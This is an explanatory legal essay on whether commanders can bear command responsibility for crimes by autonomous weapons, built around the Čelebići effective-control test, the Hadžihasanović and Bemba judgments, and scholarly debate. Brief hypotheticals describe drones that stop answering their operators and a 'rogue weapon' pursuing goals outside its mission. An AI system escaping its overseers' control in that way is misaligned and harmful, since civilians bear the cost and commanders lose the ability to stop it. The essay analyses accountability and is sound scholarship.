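# Effective Control over Autonomous Weapons: When Can a Commander Prevent a Machine's Crimes?

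## Background on command responsibility and autonomous weapons

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes a superior liable for crimes by people under the superior's effective control if the superior failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The superior need not have ordered or wanted them. Lawyers also call the doctrine superior responsibility because it covers civilian leaders as well as officers.

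Command responsibility developed around human soldiers. Armed forces now also use weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and when such a weapon kills civilians, the commander who sent it out is an obvious person to blame. Whether command responsibility can apply to that commander depends heavily on the requirement of effective control, which the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal defined in its Čelebići judgments as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

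### The elements and their sources

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, contained no rule on superiors who fail to act. Judges outlined one in postwar trials, according to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties protecting people in war, also contained no such rule.

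States wrote command responsibility into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and, where necessary, suppress breaches by the people under them, and to report breaches to the authorities. A commander who does these things is not liable under Article 86. The ICRC also regards command responsibility as customary law that applies in both civil wars and wars between states.

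Three international courts have since applied the doctrine. The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) in 1994, each to try crimes from a particular conflict, and both have closed. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is permanent. Its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (Centre for International Law, 1998), gives it jurisdiction over the most serious international crimes. The ICC is complementary to national courts, meaning that it takes a case only when they are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly.

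The rule on command responsibility is almost identical in Article 7(3) of the ICTY Statute and Article 6(3) of the ICTR Statute. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is longer and treats military commanders and other superiors separately.

| Provision | Who is liable | What the superior must know | What the superior must fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Superiors of the person who commits the breach | Knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude it | Take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress the breach |
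| ICTY Statute, Article 7(3) | The superior of the person who commits the crime | Knew or had reason to know | Take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders, and people effectively acting as such | Knew or should have known | Take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or refer it to the authorities |
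| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, for activities within their effective responsibility and control | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crime | The same as for military commanders |

Legal definitions of command responsibility differ in wording, but lawyers generally find three elements in all of them. The first is a superior-subordinate relationship. The ICTY and ICTR looked for actual power over the perpetrator rather than formal rank, so a person with no official position can qualify. The second is actual or constructive knowledge, meaning that the superior knew, had reason to know, or should have known what was going on. A court may infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence but may not presume it, and a superior who makes no effort to stay informed can still be liable. The third is a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.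 The ICRC stresses that the law requires only measures within the superior's power, so the doctrine is not strict liability.

Control therefore determines who counts as a superior for the purposes of command responsibility, since a person who could neither prevent nor punish the crimes does not. It also limits a superior's liability to failing to take the steps that their control made possible. The ICRC's summary of the post-war trials lists the ability to prevent the crime separately from authority over the subordinate. The later tribunals treated this ability as the test of whether that authority was real.

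### How this differs from ordering or committing a crime

Command responsibility applies to a commander who learns that a gun crew has been shelling villages, or has good reason to suspect it, and does nothing about it. A commander who tells the crew to shell a village, or who fires the gun, is instead prosecuted for the act of ordering or committing the crime.

Under command responsibility, the prosecution does not have to find an order, which may never have been written down or even given. In the case law of the ICTY and ICTR, it also did not have to show that the superior's inaction directly caused the crime. The Rome Statute may require more, because Article 28 covers crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly, and lawyers disagree about how strong a link those words require. But the prosecution has the additional burden of proving that the superior had effective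 control over whoever committed the crime.

The distinction between committing a crime and failing to prevent one also applies to autonomous weapons. An officer who deliberately sends such a weapon against civilians is using it much like a rifle, and a court could convict that officer of an intentional attack without relying on the doctrine of command responsibility. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats this case as relatively clear. The harder case is an officer who sends the weapon out for a lawful purpose and does not stop it when it goes wrong.

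### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bo and colleagues use a similar working definition and describe how these weapons function. Designers and users give the weapon a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing it should attack, in terms its sensors can detect. The weapon applies force when something in its surroundings matches the profile. The people who launch it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when.

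A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), counts naval mines among the early examples because they explode in response to pressure or magnetism without human supervision. AI allows a much wider range of targets and settings, and makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's September 2026 report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*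 (2026), 128 countries accepted the report.

The agreement does not fully settle which components count as part of a weapon. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, analysis software and armed drones, the parts that spot, confirm and attack a target may change from one strike to the next. On Sari's reading, one therefore cannot always determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. This complicates a test of control, since a commander may have charge of the drones but no say over the software that feeds them targets.

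There is also no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons yet. In November 2026 the Convention's members failed to agree to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. A court trying a commander today would have to apply existing law.

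### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often classify autonomous weapons by the human's position in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon may search for and suggest targets, but it cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon or can intervene after it is activated.

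Under the definition above, Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon needs human input by default. A weapon that must wait for approval is therefore not autonomous, but one with a human on the loop is, even though the human can override it. A weapon can also be autonomous when a human has set its limits in advance. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), one of the expert group's drafts, stated expressly that a system could still fall within the description when a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.

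The Israeli-made Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target with an explosive charge. Pakistan's military said in May 2025 that it had shot down Harops launched by India. Mako cites the Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as systems that use AI to detect and engage targets once certain conditions are met, and that blur the line between supervised operation and full autonomy. We therefore cannot tell from a Harop strike alone whether a person approved it.

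The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are also a poor measure of how much control a person has. Mako's Lieber Institute essay refers to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds, with minimal scrutiny. Those operators were in the loop, but probably few of them could have caught a mistake in that time. An operator on the loop with ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation might well be better able to prevent a crime.

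### The drones and the convoy

Suppose a commander launches armed drones to search ten square kilometres for enemy vehicles. Before launch, the commander sets the boundaries of the area, the length of the mission and the type of target. The drones then search on their own and attack whatever matches their profile of a military vehicle. A convoy of trucks carrying civilians drives into the area, the software classifies the trucks as enemy vehicles, and the drones destroy them.

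Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a civilian convoy. Its commander gave no order to attack civilians and did not know the convoy was coming. A charge of ordering the attack would be hard to sustain. A charge of failing to prevent it looks more natural, but lawyers dispute whether a machine can be anyone's subordinate.

The commander could have done a good deal before launch, such as keeping the drones on the ground, drawing a smaller area or waiting until the roads were clear. How much the commander could have done after launch depends on facts missing from the story. An officer might have been watching the camera feeds with several minutes to call the drones back, or the strike might have been over within a second of the first mistaken match. There might have been three drones or three hundred. A contractor might also have altered the targeting software overnight, so that the drones were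 running different software from the version the commander had tested.

A conviction would require a crime and a guilty state of mind as well as control, and lawyers dispute the crime and the state of mind when software picks the target. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians, but this commander meant to hit military vehicles. Bo and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, would be enough, and that international law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A machine cannot be guilty of a crime, so there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Any of these problems could defeat a prosecution, however much control the commander had over the drones. Even if a court resolved them all against the commander, it would still have to decide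 separately whether the commander had the material ability to keep the drones from hitting the convoy.

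## What the Čelebići judgments mean by effective control

The Yugoslavia tribunal worked out its definition of effective control in a case about a prison camp. In 1992, early in the Bosnian war, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Bosnian Serbs in a camp near Čelebići, in central Bosnia and Herzegovina, where guards murdered and tortured detainees. The tribunal's appeals judges noted that several detainees, including a 42-year-old mother of two, had taken no part in fighting or politics.

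Four men stood trial. The judges convicted Esad Landžo, a guard, of crimes he had committed himself. The prosecution charged the other three, Zdravko Mucić, Zejnil Delalić and Hazim Delić, as the guards' superiors. According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), an official summary read out in court, the trial judges convicted Mucić as a superior, sentenced him to seven years, and acquitted Delalić on every count. They did not regard Delić as a superior either, but they sentenced him to 20 years for murder, torture and other crimes of his own. The appeals judges upheld all three findings on command responsibility but sent the sentences back for reconsideration for an unrelated reason.

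### Three men above the guards

Mucić had no document appointing him commander of the camp, and he argued that without one the prosecution had not shown what authority he had over its staff. The judges looked at what he did there. He controlled the guards, arranged transfers of detainees, helped to classify them for detention or release, and had the authority to let them go. Delić told detainees that Mucić was the commander. Mucić's own lawyers said that discipline was far better when he was in the camp than when he was away, and that he had used his "limited" authority to forbid mistreatment. Both claims implied that the guards obeyed him.

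On appeal, Mucić said that his kindnesses to detainees were acts of compassion and had nothing to do with command. The ICTY's appeals judges answered that these acts were still evidence of his powers. He also argued that his authority could only have come from Delalić, whom the trial judges had acquitted. The appeals judges considered the source of his authority irrelevant, since he in fact exercised it. The prosecution also did not have to prove when he became commander, as long as he was commander during the period in the charges.

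Delalić was more important in the region than Mucić. He coordinated between the military forces and the civilian authorities, and later commanded Tactical Group 1, a formation of the Bosnian army. The judges found that neither post gave him authority over the camp or its staff, according to IWPR, a journalism organisation that followed the trial. Prosecutors argued that he had issued orders about how the camp should function and had acted for the supreme command in Sarajevo. Late in the trial they also tried to introduce a release form with his signature. But according to the form, he was signing for the commission that investigated the detainees, so it was poor evidence that he could free anyone on his own authority.

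The judges accepted that Delić was the camp's deputy commander, but they still had to decide whether he could give the guards orders and prevent or punish their crimes. Four witnesses testified that the guards feared him and that he sometimes criticised them severely. Other evidence suggested that he had beaten detainees from the village of Bradina and then told Landžo to carry on, but the judges did not find it proven that he had ordered the beatings that followed. The judges did not accept Landžo's testimony without corroboration, including his claim that he had obeyed all of Delić's orders, partly out of fear. Delić also organised the camp's daily activities, which showed some seniority but not whether he had power over the guards. The trial judges concluded that his influence might have come simply from the guards' fear of "an intimidating and morally delinquent individual".

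Other judges might well have decided Delić's case differently, because a deputy commander who frightens the guards and tells one of them to continue a beating looks a good deal like a superior. The ICTY's appeals judges asked only whether any reasonable court could have reached the trial judges' conclusion, without weighing the evidence afresh, and held that one could. The case is therefore good authority for the legal test, but weaker authority on how much evidence a prosecutor needs to meet it.

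### Why actual power outweighs rank

The trial judgment, the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Zejnil Delalić, Zdravko Mucić, Hazim Delić, Esad Landžo* (1998), contains the fuller reasoning on who counts as a superior. The defence wanted to limit the doctrine to commanders who can issue orders to troops in their own name. American military tribunals after the Second World War had given this view some support by holding that a chief of staff, who helps a general run an army but cannot command its units, was not responsible for failing to control the troops. But the Tokyo tribunal, which tried Japanese leaders, had convicted Akira Muto, a chief of staff in the Philippines, and remarked that he had been in a position to influence policy.

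The trial judges decided that a person must hold a position of command to be liable, but that this depends on whether the person actually has powers of control over the subordinates, not on formal status. They found support in several older cases in which formal authority was incomplete or missing. Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed industries that used concentration camp labour, had claimed that he had no control over the guards who mistreated the prisoners. His judges replied that he had been in a position to do something about the mistreatment. In the trial of the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda, the tribunal dismissed as "theoretical" the idea that a battle commander with operational authority could leave discipline to somebody else.

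The Čelebići trial judges also cited an example from the official commentary on Additional Protocol I. If local civilians threaten to attack prisoners of war, the officer responsible for the prisoners must step in, even though the civilians are not officially under the officer's authority. The commentary calls this relationship indirect subordination.

On appeal, the ICTY judges gave a practical reason for the same conclusion. Many modern wars involve self-proclaimed governments and hastily assembled armies whose leaders have no formal commission. A tribunal that required formal appointment would be powerless against them. The judges held that authority from an official appointment (*de jure*) or authority that exists only in practice (*de facto*) can suffice, but that a de facto superior must have powers of control substantially similar to those of an appointed one.

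Rank is still useful evidence. The appeals judges said a court may presume that a person with legal power over subordinates also has effective control, unless there is proof to the contrary. In this case, Mucić was found to have effective control without a title, and Delić to lack it despite having one.

The 1998 judges worried that a court that looks past formalities to reach people who use them to avoid responsibility could also convict people whose link to the crimes was absent or too remote. They therefore required a superior to have effective control over the people committing the crimes, "in the sense of having the material ability to prevent and punish" those crimes. The appeals judges adopted the same test but usually wrote "prevent or punish", a difference that becomes important with machines.

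"Material" here means real or practical. A superior can exercise control directly or through other people, and the appeals judges added that how the superior exercises it does not matter. A superior may not need the power to discipline anyone personally. The appeals judges quoted an earlier ICTY ruling, in the case of the Bosnian Croat officer Tihomir Blaškić, that it may be enough to send reports to the competent authorities so that they can take proper measures.

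### Why substantial influence is not enough

Prosecutors also argued against Delalić that a person could be a superior by having substantial influence over the perpetrators, even if the perpetrators were not that person's subordinates. They sometimes defended this as a lower standard than effective control and sometimes suggested that the two were equivalent, because someone with enough influence would be able to prevent the crimes. The ICTY's appeals judges found these positions hard to reconcile and observed that influence, in its ordinary sense, need not involve control.

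They then asked whether customary law, the unwritten law that states create through practice they accept as binding, had ever recognised influence as sufficient. The prosecution relied mainly on the post-war trials:

- In the Hostage case, an American tribunal had held German generals responsible for crimes by troops outside their command. But those generals governed occupied territory, and the law gives an occupier wider duties over everything that happens there.
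- The Tokyo tribunal had convicted Muto of failing to prevent atrocities, but also of ordering, authorising and permitting them. The appeals judges could not tell whether the first conviction stood on its own.
- In the Roechling case, a French military court in Germany had convicted a steelworks manager over the abuse of forced labourers. The trial judges in Čelebići had made something of the fact that he was the owner's son-in-law. The appeals judges thought his senior posts mattered more, and that they gave him real power over the workers' conditions.

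The prosecution's best precedent was probably the conviction of Koki Hirota, Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanking. The Tokyo tribunal faulted him for not insisting before the cabinet that the army stop the atrocities. Insisting is a form of persuasion, and the Čelebići trial judges had also read the case as one about persuasion. The appeals judges described the conviction without really explaining why it didn't support the prosecution.

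The Rwanda tribunal had also endorsed the influence theory, citing the Čelebići trial judgment. The appeals judges gave this no weight because the Rwanda judges had misread the judgment. They had mistaken its description of what the Tokyo tribunal decided about Muto for the Čelebići trial judges' own conclusion.

The appeals judges held that the idea that substantial influence is enough for command responsibility lacked "sufficient support in State practice and judicial decisions", particularly for a rule that would send people to prison. This is a sound reason for caution in a criminal court, but the result is awkward, because someone who could have saved lives by speaking up may escape command responsibility if the perpetrators were free to ignore the advice. For example, a staff officer who could probably talk a commander out of launching armed drones has substantial influence, but does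 not have effective control under the Čelebići test.

The appeals judges also required a superior to be senior to the perpetrator in some hierarchy, though it may be an informal one. They imagined two soldiers or two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom could prevent the other's crime through physical force or strength of personality. They thought command responsibility was not meant for equals, because the doctrine developed for people whose position gives them authority over others. The stronger of the two might still be liable as an accomplice if standing by encouraged the crime.

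### Liability only for what was possible

Once a court has found that someone was a superior, it must decide what that person should have done. The 1998 ICTY judgment starts from the principle that international law "cannot oblige a superior to perform the impossible". Superiors are liable only for failing to take measures that were within their material possibility. The judges declined to draw up a general list of such measures because what a superior can do depends heavily on the facts.

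The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had drafted a narrower rule, under which a superior would be liable only for failing to take a measure that was both materially possible and within the superior's legal competence. The judges rejected the second condition but kept the first, so a superior who could do nothing is not liable. A camp commander who could in practice have kept a violent guard away from the detainees, however, cannot escape liability by pointing out that another office had the power to transfer guards.

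The judges reasoned that causation is not a separate requirement, because failing to punish a past crime cannot have caused it. When the charge is failure to prevent, they thought a causal link might be built in, because the crime would not have occurred if the superior had done their duty. That link makes sense only if the superior had the material ability to stop the crime.

A superior who could have stopped a crime is still not liable without the required knowledge. The ICTY's appeals judges held that some information putting the superior on notice had to be available. They rejected the prosecutors' argument that superiors who seriously neglect to inform themselves should be treated as having reason to know. Failing to set up a monitoring system, they held, might be a disciplinary offence but would not necessarily be a crime. Under that rule, a commander who could have recalled a drone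 at any moment, but had no sign that anything was wrong, would not be liable. The Rome Statute's "should have known" rule for military commanders is stricter.

### The Bemba indicators

Neither Čelebići judgment has a checklist for recognising effective control. The ICC produced one in its 2016 trial judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader whose troops committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Its judges wrote that the following factors may indicate control:

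- the commander's official position, and the tasks the commander actually carried out
- the power to issue orders, including orders to fight
- the capacity to make forces comply, including whether they did in fact follow orders
- the capacity to place units under a different command or change the command structure
- the power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the forces, and to start investigations
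- the authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them at any moment
- independent access to, and control over, the means of waging war, such as weapons and communications equipment
- control over finances
- the capacity to represent the forces in negotiations or in dealings with outsiders
- a public profile as a representative of the movement's ideology

Three factors may indicate that a commander lacks effective control: somebody else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces disregard the commander's orders, or the chain of command is weak or does not work. The judges accepted that two commanders can both have effective control over the same troops. The ICC's appeals judges overturned Bemba's conviction in 2018, mainly because of errors in the findings about the measures he had taken, and did not rule on the list of factors.

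The Bemba trial judges, following the ICTY's appeal judgment in Blaškić, described these factors as more a matter of evidence than of substantive law. The law requires only the material ability, which a court may infer from the indicators. A prosecutor may therefore prove control with two strong indicators or fail to prove it with seven of the ten. Delić's role in organising the camp's day, for example, proved little. Some indicators, such as promotion and ideology, make no sense for a machine, but that alone does not rule out control over one, because no indicator is compulsory.

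Under the same Blaškić judgment, the indicators serve only to show that the accused had the power to prevent or punish crimes, or to initiate proceedings against the perpetrators. A fact that is not evidence of any of those powers does not help the prosecution prove effective control, however closely it ties the accused to the troops.

### Hadžihasanović and the El Mujahedin detachment

The ICTY's appeals judges applied that limit in *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović, Amir Kubura* (2008), a case about a general whose army included a unit he struggled to command. Enver Hadžihasanović led the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian army until 1 November 1993. The El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of foreign and local Muslim fighters, was officially formed that August and fought alongside his troops. In October its members abducted civilians, abused them in a camp at Orašac and killed one of them, Dragan Popović.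 The trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to prevent these crimes, but the appeals judges reversed the conviction.

The trial judges had presumed from his legal authority over the detachment that he had effective control, then asked whether the evidence rebutted that presumption. The appeals judges warned that relying on the presumption alone would have been an error of law, because the prosecution must prove control beyond reasonable doubt. But the trial judges had also examined the evidence, so the appeals judges reviewed it piece by piece.

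The corps had issued three orders placing the detachment under other units. The detachment refused to obey the first and carried out the third only after Hadžihasanović had left his post. It did carry out the remaining order, of 6 September 1993, but the appeals judges thought this was as consistent with cooperation as with control. The detachment had already fought beside the corps before August, and even the trial judges had not considered it to be under his control in that period.

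The detachment's conduct in battle also suggested that the corps lacked effective control over it. The detachment took part in several of the corps' operations in September and October, but it reserved the right to decide whether to fight, so officers had to send negotiators to learn its decision. It demanded special missions, lived in its own camp, and sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. A brigade commander testified that the fighters had ignored the plan during one operation, and that he had lost 16 dead and 78 wounded that day.

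The trial judges had also reasoned that nobody else had authority over the detachment. This was doubtful, since Muslim clerics had twice persuaded it to release captives after an army order had failed. A unit may also be under nobody's control, and the appeals judges said that the trial judges' point would not have helped the prosecution even if it were true, because effective control "cannot be established by process of elimination".

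The trial judges' remaining argument was that the corps had benefited from using the detachment. They wrote that nothing had forced its commanders to use the detachment, and that by choosing to do so they had accepted full responsibility for the consequences. The appeals judges agreed that the corps may have benefited, and that this might support another form of liability if prosecutors had charged it. But they found that the benefit did not show that Hadžihasanović could prevent or punish the detachment's crimes.

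Under the Hadžihasanović judgment, a court could not find that a commander had effective control over an autonomous weapon just because the commander chose to launch it and gained from it, or because nobody else was in control. A prosecutor would need evidence of what the commander was actually able to do about the weapon.

The hardest question was whether Hadžihasanović could have used force against the detachment. On 15 October 1993 it abducted six civilians, although his deputy, Mehmed Alagić, had warned it not to. The army threatened to attack, and the detachment responded by abducting five more on 19 October. Alagić ordered their release on 20 October, but by 21 October Popović was dead. The army threatened to attack again on 29 October, and the last captive did not go free until December. The trial judges held that Hadžihasanović had the material ability to rescue the captives by force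 and should have done so.

The appeals judges said that a superior may have no way other than force to stop subordinates from committing crimes, and that using lawful force may even show the material ability to prevent the crimes. They mentioned another Bosnian general, Vahid Karavelić, who attacked some of his own subordinates in late 1993. Whether a superior who must resort to force still has effective control depends on the circumstances.

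In Hadžihasanović's case, the circumstances counted against effective control. The detachment had automatic rifles and rocket launchers. Freeing its captives would have taken a full-scale assault on its camp, which could have killed many people, including the captives. The judges compared such an assault to rescuing hostages from an enemy, and contrasted it with a police operation against a few disobedient soldiers. They described the relationship between the corps and the detachment as "quite close to overt hostility". The need for an assault was evidence that the detachment was not subordinate to him. When it announced the result, the ICTY said he could not be held responsible as a superior for the detachment's crimes.

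He remained liable for the mistreatment of detainees by soldiers of his 7th Brigade at the Zenica Music School, after the ICTY's appeals judges rejected his challenge. He had received alarming reports about the school and had made no genuine effort to have them investigated. A general could therefore be the superior of one unit but not of another that fought for the same corps, which is a good reason to examine control unit by unit, or weapon by weapon.

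### If the only way to stop a weapon is to shoot it down

Suppose the drones searching for military vehicles stop responding to their operator and head for the civilian convoy. The commander cannot recall them, but has an air defence crew that could shoot them down. No court has decided whether that ability amounts to effective control, so any answer has to rest on analogy.

The ability to destroy a weapon cannot by itself be enough for effective control. An enemy gunner may have that ability, and so may a neighbouring unit that had nothing to do with the launch. They resemble the physically stronger guard in the ICTY's example, who can stop a colleague but is not the colleague's commander. The officer who launched the drones, by contrast, had authority over how they were used.

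Under the ICTY's approach in Hadžihasanović, a court would consider what kind of force that officer would have to use. If the unit keeps interceptors ready to destroy any drone that strays, and has practised doing so over open country, using them would look rather like a police operation, and the unit's preparations would be fair evidence of a material ability to prevent the attack. If the officer would instead have to fight dozens of drones over a town, with little chance of hitting them all and a serious risk of killing people below, the situation would be much closer to the assault on the detachment's camp.

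The judges treated the need for an attack as a sign that the detachment was independent, defied orders and was nearly hostile. The analogy to a drone with a broken radio link is weak on this point, because the drone has no loyalties and is not defying anyone. The need to shoot it down therefore seems to be no evidence of whose weapon it is. But this does not help the prosecution much, because the test concerns what the commander could in fact do. A commander whose signals have no effect is no better able to prevent a crime when the cause is technical than when it is disobedience.

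A built-in self-destruct command is an instruction that the weapon carries out, so if it works reliably, it is ordinary evidence of control, like recall and redirection. Shooting the weapon down with an air defence gun overcomes it from outside. If that is the commander's only way to stop the weapon, needing to do it suggests that command over the weapon has already failed.

The gun could still matter to liability if the commander had working control until the link broke and a court accepts this as sufficient, which depends on when the law requires control to exist. The commander would then be a superior with a duty to take every necessary and reasonable measure still available, which might include shooting the drones down. A commander who had the crew, the time and a clear shot but did not give the order would have difficulty explaining why.

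## Whether control over a machine can count as effective control

A commander who sends out armed drones usually has power over both the drones and the crew who operate them. Scholars disagree about whether the drones can be the commander's subordinates, and no court has ruled on it, but hardly anyone doubts that the crew can be. Either kind of power might have saved the civilian convoy, but only power over the crew clearly counts as effective control under current law.

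### The case for treating a weapon as a subordinate

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a weapon can be a subordinate. They write about software that attacks computer networks, but most of their reasoning applies equally to drones. They turn to command responsibility because a commander who releases a weapon that picks its own targets in changing surroundings may neither intend nor foresee a resulting crime. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander committed it or helped commit it.

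Buchan and Tsagourias start from command and control, the military term for the people, equipment, procedures and legal authority through which a commander plans an operation, follows its progress and corrects it. Soldiers make many decisions of their own within this system, but their orders and training limit what they may decide. Buchan and Tsagourias think an autonomous weapon works inside the same system, with its programming setting the limits, and that its relationship to the commander "resembles and replicates" that of a soldier. The main difference is that the commander controls the weapon by technical means rather than through personal authority.

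Buchan and Tsagourias then go through the indicators from the Bemba judgment and conclude that most of them apply. A commander can give a weapon instructions, change them during the mission, monitor what it does, replace it or withdraw it. Whether these powers amount to effective control depends, in their view, on the weapon's design and programming, and on how far the commander can supervise and override it. A commander who constantly monitors a weapon and has a working command to abort would have effective control. They are much more doubtful about a weapon like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, because the plant's network had no connection to the internet and the worm could not communicate with its operators once it was inside.

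The Bemba judges counted disregard of orders as a sign that a commander lacks control. This raises the question of whether a commander also lacks control over a weapon that does something the commander did not want. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish several such situations, and the table applies their distinctions to the drones.

| Situation | Example | Effective control, according to Buchan and Tsagourias |
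|---|---|---|
| Disobedience | A crew member refuses an order to recall the drones | Lacking |
| Unexpected execution of an order | The drones misread their sensor data and attack civilian trucks as military vehicles | Still within the commander's framework, though the degree of control may be in doubt |
| A target that nobody specified | The drones attack an armoured vehicle of the permitted type that the commander did not know about | Within the framework, but the degree of control depends on the circumstances |
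| A rogue weapon | The drones abandon the search and pursue a goal outside the mission | Lacking |

The Čelebići test concerns what the commander could do, so the reason for a weapon's behaviour matters less than whether the commander's next instruction would have worked. Buchan and Tsagourias are right that software which mistakes a truck for a tank has not disobeyed an order. The mistaken strike may therefore fall within the commander's framework, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the commander could have stopped it. A drone that has strayed far from its mission but still responds to a shutdown command is easier to stop than one that is following its instructions exactly in a valley with no radio signal.

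### Control over a tool and control over people

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. Her simplest objection is that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. They choose where to point a howitzer, how long to fire it and when to take it out of service, yet nobody considers it a subordinate.

Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that a howitzer does not choose its targets, so the commander has no decision-making to supervise. That is a fair reply, but it changes the argument. The weapon's own ability to choose, rather than the commander's powers over it, now has to show that it is a subordinate, and the Bemba indicators do not help establish that ability.

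Spadaro mainly argues that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. She relies partly on treaty wording. Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces under a commander's command and to "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute refers to "forces", which commentators take to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. She also quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who argues that soldiers and weapons differ in kind because only soldiers have legal obligations.

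The other part of her case comes from the military principle of responsible command, from which command responsibility developed. Commanders train their soldiers and build a culture of respect for the law, and they rely on the soldiers already having some common sense and basic morality. They also delegate authority to people who then share responsibility for how they use it. Spadaro argues that a commander cannot train a weapon in this sense or hand responsibility to it. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons also warned against treating such weapons as if they were human.

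Spadaro accepts that people can control an autonomous weapon before, during and after its deployment, but she argues that the doctrine concerns a different relationship. Her argument is persuasive as a reading of the current law. The Čelebići appeals judges rejected substantial influence because it lacked support in state practice, and a court would presumably want such practice before it recognised a machine as a subordinate. The US Defense Department's law of war manual, which Spadaro cites, weighs against that recognition because it states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and not on weapons.

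### Reasons not to exclude machines at the outset

Command responsibility developed around relationships between people, but Oimann and Salatino (2025) argue that this history is no reason in itself to exclude machines. Courts have already extended the doctrine to a man with no letter of appointment, in Čelebići, and to civilians in other cases. These cases all involved control over people, so they show only that the doctrine can adapt.

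Oimann and Salatino's more relevant reason is that a commander still sets the general terms on which a weapon operates, including where, when, how and against whom it may use force. This begins an argument for effective control, because someone who sets those terms can often prevent a crime by setting them differently.

In a psychology experiment by Kneer and Christen, people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged a commander whose subordinate, either a human pilot or an autonomous system, had committed a war crime. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases, while German and American participants held the commander more responsible when the subordinate was the autonomous system. In an experiment by Caspar and colleagues, people who gave orders rated their own responsibility higher when the orders went to a robot than when they went to a human.

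These findings suggest that many people would not be shocked to see a commander convicted over a machine's actions, but they do not show that the commander could have stopped the machine. The participants may have blamed the commander only for launching it, which was not enough for effective control in Hadžihasanović. Oimann and Salatino also report that American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and battlefield promotions. The power to promote is one of the Bemba indicators, but promoting a robot does not make a commander more able to stop it.

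Oimann and Salatino urge caution. In other experiments, both the people who gave orders in a hierarchy and those who carried them out felt less agency over the results. Oimann and Salatino argue for examining whether the doctrine can work with machines, but they do not show that control over a machine meets the Čelebići test.

### The argument from punishment

Spadaro has another argument, which concerns effective control directly. It runs as follows:

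1. Effective control is the material ability to perform a superior's duties, which are to prevent crimes, to repress them and to submit them to the competent authorities.
2. A superior cannot punish a machine, and no authority can prosecute one, so the superior can never repress a machine's crimes or submit them to the authorities.
3. A superior who can never perform these two duties does not have effective control.
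4. Therefore, nobody has effective control over a machine in the sense that command responsibility requires.

The first premise is close to what the Bemba trial judges wrote, but it differs in one important way. They defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* submit the matter to the authorities, a definition Spadaro herself quotes.

The second premise is mostly sound. Punishment usually aims at retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation or incapacitation, and Spadaro thinks that deactivating or reprogramming a weapon hardly serves any of them. This is slightly overstated, since deactivating a dangerous weapon does incapacitate it. But nobody can deter a drone by threatening it, or condemn it morally in a way that means anything to it. American courts can convict companies, which are not human either, but the people behind them bear the fines and lost licences.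 Legislators might one day give machines legal personality, but for now the ICC can try only natural persons.

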